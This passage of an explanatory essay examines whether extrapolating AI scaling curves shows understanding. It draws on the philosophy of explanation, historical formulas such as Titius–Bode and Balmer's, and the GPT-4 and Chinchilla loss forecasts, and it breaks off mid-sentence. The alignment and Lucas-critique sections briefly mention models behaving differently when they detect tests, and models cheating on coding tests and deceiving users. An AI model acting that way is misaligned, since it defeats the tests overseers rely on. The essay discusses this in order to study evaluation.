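# Prediction without understanding in forecasts of AI capabilities

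## Forecasting a system without knowing how it works

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can accurately forecast some of a model's properties without knowing how it works. Before training a new model, they can estimate its average error in predicting text, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. But they cannot say what computation the model will use to answer a question about tax law, and they mostly still cannot after training it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the whole field as one in which systems have remarkable capabilities but researchers have a limited grasp of how or why they work.

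Forecasters make these predictions by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. This method can be called black-box extrapolation, because the forecaster never has to look inside the system. People disagree about whether success with it shows that anyone understands the system, and that disagreement is much older than AI.

### Training, loss, compute and benchmarks

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random, so its first probabilities are useless. During training, a program feeds the model a passage from a huge collection of text, works out which small change to each parameter would have made the token that really came next more probable, and shifts all the parameters slightly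 in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Any procedures the model ends up with for handling grammar or tax law come from these shifts, not from rules or facts written in by engineers, and they are spread across the parameters in a form that nobody designed to be readable.

The training loss measures how far off the probabilities are. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

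that is, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. A model that always gave the true token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and one that always gave it one tenth, a loss of 2.30. Perfect certainty would score zero, which no model reaches on ordinary text, because people do not write predictably enough. The loss is a single number that averages over an enormous quantity of small guesses.

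Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, usually counted in additions and multiplications. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text. The developer chooses both beforehand, so compute is a natural horizontal axis for a forecast. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers. A model's result on a benchmark is called a downstream score, and predicting that score from the loss is a separate problem.

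In an invented example, a developer trains three small models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and measures losses of 4.00, 3.60 and 3.24. Each step multiplies the loss by 0.9. If that continues, the next three losses will be 2.92, 2.62 and 2.36, and the last of these is the forecast for a model with a thousand times the compute of the largest so far. But a straight line also passes within 0.02 of all three points, and it gives about 2.1 for the same model. The line would fall below zero after about six more steps, and a loss cannot be negative, so there is some reason to prefer the other curve in this case. Often there is no such reason. The forecaster chooses the type of curve, or functional form, and two forms that fit all the measurements so far can give very different forecasts further out. Neither form involves any claim about what goes on inside the model.

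A loss forecast also covers only the first stage of developing a modern model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power when it answers.

### Prediction, explanation and understanding

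*Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* quotes a broad philosophical definition of prediction that Wesley Salmon gave in 1978: inference from the observed to the unobserved, whether past or future. An advance prediction is stricter, a forecast recorded before anyone knows the result. The difference matters a lot when fitting curves, because someone who already has the result can nearly always find a curve that fits it.

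*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) distinguishes a description, which details how a phenomenon unfolds within the observed range, from an explanation, which gives the reason it has to unfold that way. The most important kind for AI is the mechanistic explanation, an account of the parts and processes that produce a result. Posner and colleagues write a mechanism as a pair, m = (V, f), where V stands for the entities and their properties and f for the activities through which those entities change. Anyone who knows both can predict what would happen if one of the parts changed.

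Understanding is harder to pin down, and philosophers do not agree on it. A workable sense is this: people understand a system to the extent that they have an explanation of it and can use the explanation to work out what the system would do in circumstances unlike those they have measured. (Whether a language model itself understands anything is a separate argument.)

The philosopher Carl Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, retells an example from Galileo. Gunners already knew from practice that a cannon fires farthest at an elevation of 45 degrees, and Galileo derived this from laws of motion. In modern notation, the range is v² sin(2θ)/g, where v is the speed of the shot, θ the elevation and g the acceleration due to gravity, and this is greatest at 45 degrees. The formula also implies that shots at 40 and 50 degrees land at the same distance, which Galileo thought perhaps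 nobody had ever observed. The gunners were as reliable as Galileo about the 45-degree angle, but his theory also answered a question they had not tested.

### Do explanation and prediction have the same form?

Hempel had earlier defended a much tighter link between prediction and explanation. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) start with a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops, because the glass warms first and expands, leaving more room for the mercury. It then rises as the heat reaches it, because mercury expands more than glass. They analyse this explanation as an argument. Its premises are particular conditions (a glass tube, mercury, hot water) and general laws (how glass and mercury expand, how slowly glass conducts heat), and its conclusion is the event. For the explanation to be sound, the conclusion must follow logically from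 the premises, the derivation must need the laws, and the premises must be testable and true.

They point out that the same scheme fits prediction. Premises supplied after the event explain it, and the same premises supplied beforehand predict it. The difference is "of a pragmatic character", so an account that could not have been used to predict the event is an incomplete explanation. "The car overturned because a tyre burst" is incomplete by this standard, because many cars with burst tyres stay upright.

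Taken literally, the thesis makes a successful loss forecast an explanation. The particular condition is the amount of compute, the law is the fitted curve, and the loss follows by arithmetic. If the curve holds in general, the argument meets all four conditions. Yet a reader still does not learn from it why the loss came out as it did. Hempel and Oppenheim could partly answer that a law can itself need explaining by a more general one, as Newton's laws explain Galileo's law of falling bodies. No theory of comparable standing yet does this for the loss of language models. A more fundamental difficulty is that a valid deduction need not be an explanation. Posner and colleagues review the standard cases against the 1948 account. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and can equally deduce the height from the shadow, though the shadow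 does not explain the height. A falling barometer accompanies an approaching storm but does not cause it.

By 1965 Hempel had split the thesis in two. He defended the claim that every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction, but left open whether every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation.

Michael Scriven, Hempel's most persistent critic, attacked the claim that explanations must be able to predict. Paresis, a late and severe form of syphilis, occurs only in people who have had untreated syphilis, so the earlier infection seems to explain a patient's paresis. But only a small share of people with syphilis ever develop it, so the right forecast for any one of them is that they will not. Hempel replied that a necessary condition is not an explanation by itself, just as having bought a ticket does not explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes. Scriven also described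 a bridge that collapses from metal fatigue, where the only proof that the fatigue was severe enough is the collapse. Hempel answered that an engineer who had known the severity in advance could have predicted the fall. This reply saves the thesis but weakens it, because the thesis now concerns what an ideally informed person could have forecast and has little bearing on real investigators. As with the bridge, a correct explanation of why an AI model misbehaved might well be available only afterwards.

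Cases of prediction without explanation bear more directly on curve fitting. Israel Scheffler and Scriven both argued that a prediction can rest on a finite list of data with no explanatory force. A long record of tosses of one coin is a good basis for forecasting the share of heads in the next batch, but it explains none of the tosses. Hempel's own example was Koplik spots, small white spots inside the cheeks that are an early sign of measles. They allow a doctor to predict the fever, but they do not cause it. Hempel still hesitated to accept the argument, because on some theories of statistics the coin forecast is sound only if the tosses are random trials of a certain kind, and that assumption, once spelled out, is itself a general law. Curve fits carry a similar assumption, that the next model belongs to the same series as the earlier ones, and the data points do not guarantee it.

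In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), Stephen Toulmin used ancient astronomy to argue that forecasting power and understanding are different achievements, and that a people could have either one without the other. Babylonian astronomers found arithmetical patterns in long records of the sky and used them to forecast events such as eclipses, without a theory of what the moon was or why it moved. The Ionian thinkers, Greeks on the coast of what is now Turkey, had many theories but forecast badly. Anaximander, for example, held that the sun was fire showing through a hole in a hollow wheel, and that an eclipse happened when the hole was blocked. He was trying to explain what an eclipse is, but his theory couldn't be used to predict when one would occur.

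His picture of the Babylonians may be too simple. Steele (2025), in *The place of theory in Babylonian astral science*, reports that historians remain divided over whether the work was theoretical or merely fitted numbers to data. Specialists in the period all count it as science, but some non-specialists do not. Even if the history turns out otherwise, recent cases support the logical point. Posner and colleagues cite an experiment in which Vafa and co-workers trained neural networks on planetary orbits. The networks predicted the trajectories accurately, but the researchers consistently failed to find Newton's mechanics when they probed the networks for it.

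### Advance prediction as a test of understanding

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some researchers worry that good behaviour in tests may not show that a model is aligned, because the model could behave well there for reasons that would not hold elsewhere. Some therefore want developers to show that they understand a model by predicting its behaviour in advance. Alex Turner and Evan Hubinger are among those who have argued about such tests. The tests are appealing because a recorded forecast can turn out wrong in public, whereas almost anyone can give a plausible explanation of a neural network's behaviour after the fact.

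The proposal can mean at least three things, which people tend to confuse. It can mean that prediction is necessary for understanding, so someone who cannot predict a model does not understand it. It can mean that prediction is sufficient, so anyone who predicts the model well understands it. Or it can mean only that each successful prediction makes understanding more likely.

A successful curve fit shows that predicting a system is not sufficient for understanding it, since the developer in the opening example predicts the loss without knowing how the model works. Running a copy of a trained model is an even simpler counterexample. Nguyen notes that neural networks, unlike the objects of physics, are fully specified in mathematics and code, so the obstacle to theory is making sense of them. Anyone with a copy can therefore forecast the model's answers by running the copy on the same inputs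 (with the same random choices, if it makes any), but this teaches them nothing about how the model works.

Some people predict without understanding, but this is no evidence that others understand without predicting, so it doesn't weaken the necessity claim. Any threat to that claim comes from cases like paresis, or from Toulmin's remark that Darwin's theory explains the origin of species although no scientist has used it to foretell a new one. Hempel answered that natural selection explains a particular extinction only when combined with detailed facts about the animals and their surroundings, and that those facts would also have supported at least a probabilistic forecast.

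A correct forecast is evidence of understanding only to the extent that people who understand the system are more likely to make it than people who don't. Suppose researchers who understand a model would get a certain forecast right 90% of the time, and a curve fitter who doesn't would get it right 80% of the time. Someone who started at even odds that the forecaster understood the model should move to about 53% after a correct forecast. If the curve fitter would have been right only 10% of the time, they should move to 90%. Loss forecasts are therefore weak evidence of understanding, because extrapolation also predicts loss well. A correct forecast about something that no past curve covers would count for much more, as Galileo's did for the 40- and 50-degree shots. Nguyen finds few such forecasts in deep learning, where the known regularities typically support predictions only within closely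 related settings, whereas the law of gravity applies both to objects on the ground and to the moon's orbit.

It also matters whether a forecast is about a capability or a propensity. A capability is something a model can do when it tries. Safety testers look first for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out a network attack. A propensity is how often a model does something when left to choose. For example, writing working malware is a capability, while how often a model would plant malware unasked during an ordinary programming job is a propensity. Loss and most benchmark scores bear on capabilities. Alignment is largely about propensities, and a forecast of what a model can do does not predict how it will behave.

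Capabilities and propensities also differ in how well test results apply to real-world use. A single success in a test shows that a model has a capability, but a failure shows less, since the testers may not have drawn out the model's best work. A propensity is a rate that holds for the circumstances in which it was measured. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real-world deployment. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a curve through test results may forecast next year's test results very well and still be wrong about how the model behaves in deployment. Bengio and colleagues warn that harmful capabilities could also go undetected before release.

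## Older formulas that predicted before anyone could explain them

Scientists have often used a formula only because it fitted the numbers, as the Babylonians in Toulmin's account did with eclipses. Some of these formulas kept working for as long as anyone tested them, while others failed within a few decades. The Titius–Bode rule for the distances of the planets and Balmer's formula for the light of hydrogen both lacked a mechanism, and both gave correct values that their inventors had not used to devise them, but only Balmer's turned out to follow from an exact law.

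### The Titius–Bode rule

In 1766 the German astronomer Johann Daniel Titius slipped two paragraphs of his own into a book he was translating. He divided the distance from the Sun to Saturn, the outermost planet then known, into 100 parts, and noticed that Mercury lay at about 4 parts, Venus at 4 + 3, the Earth at 4 + 6 and Mars at 4 + 12. Johann Elert Bode repeated the pattern in 1772. With the Earth's distance from the Sun as the unit, it is

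distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n

| Body | n | Rule | Actual distance | Error of the rule | Discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | (second term dropped) | 0.4 | 0.39 | 3% | antiquity |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 3% | antiquity |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% | – |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 | 5% | antiquity |
| Ceres | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1% | 1801 |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% | antiquity |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.58 | 4% | antiquity |
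| Uranus | 6 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 2% | 1781 |
| Neptune | 7 | 38.8 | 30.1 | 29% | 1846 |

The Titius-Bode rule, a numerical series for the planets' distances from the Sun, included a distance of 2.8 astronomical units, where no object was known. Titius supposed that Mars had undiscovered moons there, and Bode expected a planet. When William Herschel discovered Uranus close to the next distance in the series, Bode urged his colleagues to search the gap, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres in it. Astronomers widely accepted the rule until 1846, when Johann Galle found Neptune much closer to the Sun than the rule predicted. Galle knew where to look because Urbain Le Verrier had calculated a position using Newton's theory of gravity.

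The two successes were better evidence than they may seem now. Each of the rule's outer distances is about double the one before, so a planet placed at random on a logarithmic scale would land within 2% of one of them only about 6% of the time. Two such hits would happen by chance about once in 300 tries. But Ceres was easier to predict than that. Someone without a formula for the other planets could have assumed only that the missing body divided the gap between Mars and Jupiter into two equal ratios, which would have put it at √(1.52 × 5.20) = 2.81.

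That kind of regular spacing has a plausible cause, which is that a planet needs clear space around it in proportion to its distance from the Sun. If each planet clears a fraction V of its distance on either side and the planets are packed tightly, each lies (1 + V)/(1 − V) times as far out as the last. With V equal to one third, the distances double at every step. In *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, Hayes and Tremaine (1997) generated thousands of imaginary systems of nine planets at random distances and discarded those whose planets were too close together to be stable. They fitted a Titius–Bode formula to each remaining system, leaving all three of its numbers free. Under the stricter stability rules, the random systems fitted about as well as the real one.

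Hayes and Tremaine also tried allowing every system one empty gap and up to three ignored planets. The real Solar System then fitted much better than the random ones, but astronomers had invented those exceptions to suit the Solar System. Earlier statisticians had disagreed about how strongly the evidence supported the rule. I. J. Good calculated in 1969 that the planets' distances favoured a real law over chance by a factor of between 300 and 700. Two years later, Bradley Efron got a factor of 1.6 by assuming that even under chance the gaps between planets would grow with distance from the Sun. Hayes and Tremaine object that this assumption has no physical basis.

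Evidence from planets around other stars hasn't settled the matter. *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications* (2020) compares real systems with 900 random ones and concludes that the real systems that fit the relation are not random, because their planets influence one another. This conclusion agrees with Hayes and Tremaine about regular spacing but doesn't specifically support the relation's numbers, 0.4, 0.3 and 2.

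### Balmer's formula for hydrogen

Glowing hydrogen gives off light at certain exact wavelengths, which show up as bright lines when a prism spreads the light out. In 1885 Johann Jakob Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, had precise measurements of four of these lines by the physicist Anders Ångström. By trial and error he arrived at

wavelength = h × m² / (m² − 4), for m = 3, 4, 5, 6

where h is 3645.6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For m = 3 the formula gives 6562.08, and Ångström had measured 6562.10. The worst of the four misses was about one part in 40,000, which Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*, thought was probably within the error of the measurements.

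Balmer's formula for hydrogen's spectral lines gives a line at 3969.65 ångströms for m = 7, which Balmer did not know existed. He supposed that either hydrogen rarely emitted it or his formula did not hold generally. Then a colleague, Eduard Hagenbach, told him that two astronomers, Vogel and Huggins, had already measured it, along with several more lines in the ultraviolet. The formula matched five lines that Balmer had not used to derive it, all to within 0.1%, though its values were slightly high. He also listed wavelengths up to m = 17 and wrote that only observation could decide whether the formula held that far.

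Balmer also guessed that the 4 in the formula was 2², and that other whole numbers in place of the 2 would give further families of lines. He was right that the families existed but wrong about where. With 3² and the same h, his formula puts the first line of the next family at 8,333 ångströms, and the real one is at about 18,750. Johannes Rydberg's version of 1888 gets it right:

1/wavelength = R × (1/n² − 1/m²)

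For n = 2, this is exactly Balmer's formula, with R = 4/h, so measurements of Balmer's own lines could not have shown which version to extend. Rydberg's version continued to hold for the families of lines found later, by August Pfund in 1924 for n = 5 and by Curtis Humphreys in 1953 for n = 6, according to the magazine Spectroscopy.

Niels Bohr derived the formula in 1913, fifteen years after Balmer's death. In his model of the hydrogen atom, the electron can have only certain energies, equal to −E/n² for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. When it drops from level m to level n, the atom emits light that carries away the difference, E × (1/n² − 1/m²). The wavelength of light is inversely proportional to this energy, which gives Rydberg's formula. Bohr could also calculate R from Planck's constant and the mass and charge of the electron, whereas Rydberg had to measure it from the spectrum. And he could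 work out the effect of changing a part of the atom. If the nucleus had twice the charge, a single electron around it should emit light at a quarter of the wavelength. From this he concluded that some lines astronomers had attributed to hydrogen came from helium. Physicists replaced Bohr's model in the 1920s but kept the formula.

### Telling the two apart in advance

Researchers who expect someone to explain the regularities of deep learning one day, as physicists explained Kepler's and Boyle's laws, are in effect betting that those regularities are more like Balmer's formula, which Bohr later explained, than Bode's rule, which failed for Neptune. It would help to know whether anyone could have told the two kinds of formula apart before those outcomes were known.

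The number of successful predictions would have helped only a little in judging which formula to trust. The Titius–Bode rule had two by 1801, and Balmer's formula had five when he published it. Precision was probably the best clue. David Gregory's 1715 astronomy textbook put Mars at 15 and Saturn at 95 on a scale where the rule gives 16 and 100. Astronomers therefore had reason to think that the rule was wrong by about 5% for two of the six planets it was built on, whereas the errors in Balmer's formula for his original four lines were about as small as the possible errors in Ångström's measurements.

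The Titius–Bode rule also had more freedom to fit. Its inventors chose three numbers, made an exception for Mercury and left a place empty, all to match six planets. Balmer's formula has one measured constant for four lines, although he also chose its form by looking at those lines. The Titius–Bode rule also had to extrapolate further. Each further step doubles the distance, while all the lines beyond Balmer's ninth have wavelengths within about 3% above 3645.6 ångströms. Balmer's prediction for a new family of lines, far outside his data, was wrong.

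Philosophers call it accommodation when someone builds a theory to fit data, and prediction when the theory fits data that played no part in building it. In this sense Balmer predicted his fifth line, although Vogel had already measured it. Many people feel that prediction is better evidence, but John Maynard Keynes called its special virtue "altogether imaginary", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). He argued that a hypothesis should be judged by how well the data and earlier knowledge support it, whether it came before or after the data.

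Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, take a middle position. Measurements contain noise, and a sufficiently flexible formula can fit the noise as well as the pattern. This overfitting makes the formula worse at predicting new data even as its fit to the old data improves. They suggest that accommodation, which means fitting a theory to data already known, is a poor method only when people fail to guard against overfitting. A successful prediction is then a sign that the theory was not overfit, which matters most to someone who can't check how it was built.

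In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate how accurately a type of curve will predict new data, which helps guard against using too many adjustable numbers. The estimate is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting curve gives to the data it was fitted to, minus one for each adjustable number. An extra number is therefore worth adding only if it raises that logarithm by more than one.

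A later attempt to fix the Titius–Bode rule shows why such a penalty is needed. In 1913 the astronomer Mary Blagg published a version with a ratio of 1.7275 instead of 2, four more constants for each system of planets or moons, and a correction curve drawn from the observed distances. It matched Neptune's distance to within 0.2%, but she had used that distance to build the formula. For Pluto, which Clyde Tombaugh discovered in 1930, the formula was off by about 6%.

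Guarding against overfitting would still not have made the Titius–Bode rule safe to extrapolate. Akaike's estimate applies to new data that arise in the same way and over the same range as the old. Neptune lay well beyond the known planets, and a forecast for an AI model trained with a hundred times more compute than any earlier one also falls outside the range of its data.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

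A forecaster also has to choose what to plot progress against, such as time or cumulative production. Moore's law began as the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and economists now use the name for any cost that falls by a constant percentage per year. Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacturing, which found that unit cost fell as a power of cumulative production, the total number of aeroplanes built so far, so that each doubling of the total cut the cost by the same percentage. Wright attributed the savings to better tools and workers' growing experience, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016).

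Suppose a product costs 100, each doubling of cumulative production cuts its cost by 20%, and the total doubles every year for three years. The factories then stop expanding and make four units a year.

| Year | Cumulative production | Cost by Wright's law | Cost by Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 51 | 51 |
| 4 | 12 | 45 | 41 |
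| 5 | 16 | 41 | 33 |
| 6 | 20 | 38 | 26 |

For the first three years, Wright's law and Moore's law agree exactly, so a forecaster could not tell from the costs which was right. If the logarithm of cumulative production grows by r a year, and the logarithm of cost changes by ω for each unit of that growth, as in Wright's law, then the logarithm of cost changes by ωr a year, which is Moore's law. Once production stops growing exponentially, the two laws give different forecasts.

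Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested both laws on 51 products and technologies. They repeatedly pretended to be at some point in the past, estimated a trend from the previous few years and compared the forecast with what happened. The two laws did about equally well, because cumulative production usually grows along a fairly smooth exponential. They also worked out how fast errors should grow. For Moore's law, the expected squared error (on a logarithmic scale) is

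K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K² is the variance of the yearly changes, τ is how many years ahead the forecast goes, and m is the number of past yearly changes behind it. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from having estimated the trend on limited data. With m = 5, the typical error ten years out is five times the typical error one year out. And this assumes that the trend itself never changes.

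Lafond and colleagues find that Moore's law is as good as Wright's law for an ordinary forecast, and more convenient. But a government that wants to know whether subsidising solar panels would make them cheaper needs Wright's law, and needs increased production to actually cause the fall in cost. The data may not show that it does, since falling prices also lead people to buy more, which raises production.

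The Second World War offered a way to separate the effects of experience and time on costs. American military production rose and then fell, so cumulative production no longer tracked the calendar closely, according to a summary by INET Oxford, an economics institute, of work by Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer. Demand also came more from the war than from low prices. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) found that experience and general technological progress over time had contributed about equally to falling costs. A forecaster who relied on either law alone would have missed about half of what drove costs down.

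AI forecasts have the same ambiguity. As long as developers increase training compute exponentially, a curve of capability against date can fit as well as a curve of capability against compute. If that growth slowed, the two curves would give different forecasts.

### The Lucas critique

Sometimes a forecast gives people a reason to change what they do. The economist Robert Lucas made this point in 1976 about the statistical models that governments used to choose policies. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) states that policymakers cannot count on an estimated relationship between two economic variables to persist once they adopt a policy meant to exploit it. Lucas acknowledged that the idea was not entirely new, and he built on an argument by Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps about inflation and unemployment.

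In past data, years of higher inflation tended to have lower unemployment, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. A government might conclude that it could buy lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But suppose the true relationship, in per cent, is

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

In a simple example, unemployment is 6% when inflation matches expectations, and falls to 5% when people expect 2% inflation and get 4%. A statistician studying years when expectations stayed at 2% will find that two extra points of inflation go with one point less unemployment. If the government then holds inflation at 4% permanently, people come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and unemployment returns to 6%. The statistician's finding was accurate for the earlier years, but it depended on expectations that the new policy changed.

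How much this matters in a given case is an empirical question. Keynesian economists tested whether policy changes had altered people's behaviour in this way, and they mostly looked for other causes of the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

AI developers could run into the same problem when they act on a measured pattern. Suppose past models that cheated more on programming tests also deceived users more often. A developer might train the next model until it stops cheating on the tests, and expect deception to fall as much as the old curve implies. But nobody had trained the earlier models against that measure, and the new training might remove the cheating without reducing the deception. The developer would have to measure deception separately to find out.

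## Scaling laws and the forecast of GPT-4's training loss

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's training loss is probably the best-known success of black-box extrapolation in AI. It relied on a scaling law, a formula that researchers had adopted, as Balmer adopted his, because it fitted the measurements. Jared Kaplan and colleagues brought such formulas into general use with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss follows smooth power laws over many orders of magnitude, falling as developers add parameters, training text or compute.

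### How a loss forecast works

To forecast the loss of a large model, a developer first trains a series of small ones by the same method on the same mixture of text, and measures each one's loss on text that it did not see in training. The developer then fits a curve such as

L(C) = a × C^b + c

where C is compute and b is a negative number, so the first term shrinks towards zero as compute grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, a floor that no amount of compute would get the model below. It is above zero because ordinary text is never fully predictable.

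For any given c, the formula is a straight line on logarithmic axes:

log(L − c) = log a + b × log C

A fitting program can try different values of c, find the best line for each, and keep the combination that best fits the measurements. The forecast is the value of the resulting curve at the large model's compute.

The floor is hard to estimate because small models are still far above it. In the earlier invented example, a power law with a floor of zero fitted losses of 4.00, 3.60 and 3.24 exactly and forecast a loss of 2.36. If the third measurement had been 3.28, a power law with a floor of 2.0 would have fitted exactly, and the forecast would have been 2.66. A change of 0.04 in one measurement moves the forecast by 0.30, so three small models are too few.

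Leaving the floor out of a power law can make its forecasts worse. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tests this on Pythia, a public family of language models. A power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding a floor cut the average error on held-out models from 22% to 6% for one version of the family and from 22% to 10% for another.

A forecaster can also split compute into its two ingredients. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted

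L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the penalty for a limited model and the third is the penalty for limited text. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values N^0.34 is about 4,870 and D^0.28 is about 2,520, so

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

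A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. Under the formula, this would rise to just over 18% with unlimited parameters and text.

### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss from one variable, training compute, using a curve with a floor. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained by the same methods with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from the run. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data.

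That choice of text matters because a model that has memorised the test gets a low loss that reveals little else about it. *GPT 4.5*, a page of personal notes on a later OpenAI model, quotes a speaker who still regarded the codebase as the company's best held-out text. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions* puts the loss on the codebase at about 1.2 bits per word, or 0.83 in natural-logarithm units. This isn't comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94, because code is a different kind of text and a word is not the same unit as a token.

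OpenAI reports that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" and shows GPT-4 on the curve in a graph, but gives no error figure. It also withheld the model's size, training compute and training method, so outsiders cannot reproduce the forecast. OpenAI published the forecast together with the result, so readers have only its word that the prediction was made in advance.

OpenAI had a practical use for the forecast. A developer cannot afford to train a model of GPT-4's size several times to find the best settings, so OpenAI first built training methods that behaved predictably at small scales, and then used the forecast to check that they still did at the largest one. If the final loss had come out well above the line, engineers would have had reason to look for a fault in the run. The scaling law applies to models whose training goes well, so the forecast was partly a forecast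 about OpenAI's own engineering. (The same report forecasts a coding score and describes Hindsight Neglect, a task on which GPT-4 reversed an earlier trend, but those are downstream results and harder to predict.)

### How well loss forecasts hold up

Some recent tests are better documented than OpenAI's. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies the method to particle physics, using models trained on a billion jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The fit covered 136 combinations of model size and compute budget. The researchers then trained five more models, whose losses differed from the predictions by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most.

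For language, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* reanalyzes 245 of the Chinchilla training runs. A power law fitted to the 221 runs with at most 4 billion parameters predicted the 24 larger ones with an average error of 1.34%. A quadratic surface in the logarithms did better, with an error of 0.79%, although nobody proposes it as a law. A quadratic cannot level off at a floor, so its predictions must fail at some larger scale, but the data up to 4 billion parameters evidently do not show where.

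These percentages understate the error in the part of the loss that training can reduce, because the floor makes up most of the loss. In the Chinchilla calculation, 1.69 of the 1.94 is floor, so an error of 1% in the total is an error of about 8% in the reducible part. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and tests it on models of up to 600 million. The typical error is about 8% of the loss, against 5% on the runs used for the fit. The paper calls this a clean transfer, but at a loss of 1.94, an 8% error would be about 0.15, more than half of the 0.25 between Chinchilla's loss and the floor.

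*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that errors also grow with the range of the forecast, because an error in the exponent is multiplied by the logarithm of the increase in compute. If b is wrong by 0.005 and the forecast covers a 10,000-fold increase, the predicted reducible loss will be off by 0.005 × ln(10,000), or about 5%. That is tolerable, but it assumes that the curve stays the same, and a change in the training method or the mixture of data can change it.

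*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more pessimistic and describes predictable performance at scale as hard to achieve. It cites a 2025 survey by Li and co-workers, who found published scaling laws difficult to reproduce and judged those based on small models unreliable. So the method works well for a developer who controls the whole series of models and changes only their scale, but using constants from someone else's paper is much riskier.

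### Two good fits and two different recommendations

Training runs every token through every parameter, so compute is roughly proportional to N × D. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text, and can use a scaling law to decide.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and text should each grow by about 3.2 times. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the first rule makes the model more than 150 times larger and the second about 32 times.

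DeepMind tested the second rule by building Chinchilla. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Chinchilla used about the same compute, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and it beat Gopher on nearly every benchmark. Hoffmann's formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla.

Yet Kaplan's curves had fitted the measured losses well. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the disagreement came from the learning-rate schedule, which controls how the training steps shrink during a run, because Kaplan's team had not matched it to the length of each run. Later work mostly attributed the disagreement to other causes. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), traced much of it to the Kaplan team's parameter counts, which left out the embedding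 table that turns each possible token into a list of numbers.

The embedding table is a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but not of a small one's. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model with 8 layers and a width of 512 has about 25 million parameters in its layers and 26 million in the table. A model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024 has 302 million in its layers and 51 million in the table. Between the smaller model and the larger, Kaplan's count, which excludes the table, rises twelvefold, while the true total rises only sevenfold. Anyone who uses that count on small models will conclude that model size should grow faster with compute than it should. Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study with Kaplan's way of counting and Kaplan's small models, and got an exponent close to Kaplan's.

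Tomer Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected it one step at a time. They found three causes of its disagreement with Hoffmann's: Kaplan had not counted the compute used by the model's last layer, the warm-up period was too long for small models, and the optimiser settings did not suit every model size. After they fixed all three, their result closely matched Hoffmann's. They also found that the learning-rate schedule was not essential.

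Hoffmann's formula had a fault of its own. The team had estimated the best model size in three ways, two of which found the lowest loss more directly and gave between 60 and 70 billion parameters for Gopher's budget. The third was the fitted formula, which pointed to a clearly smaller model. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), recovered the data points from a graph in the paper and fitted the formula again. They got

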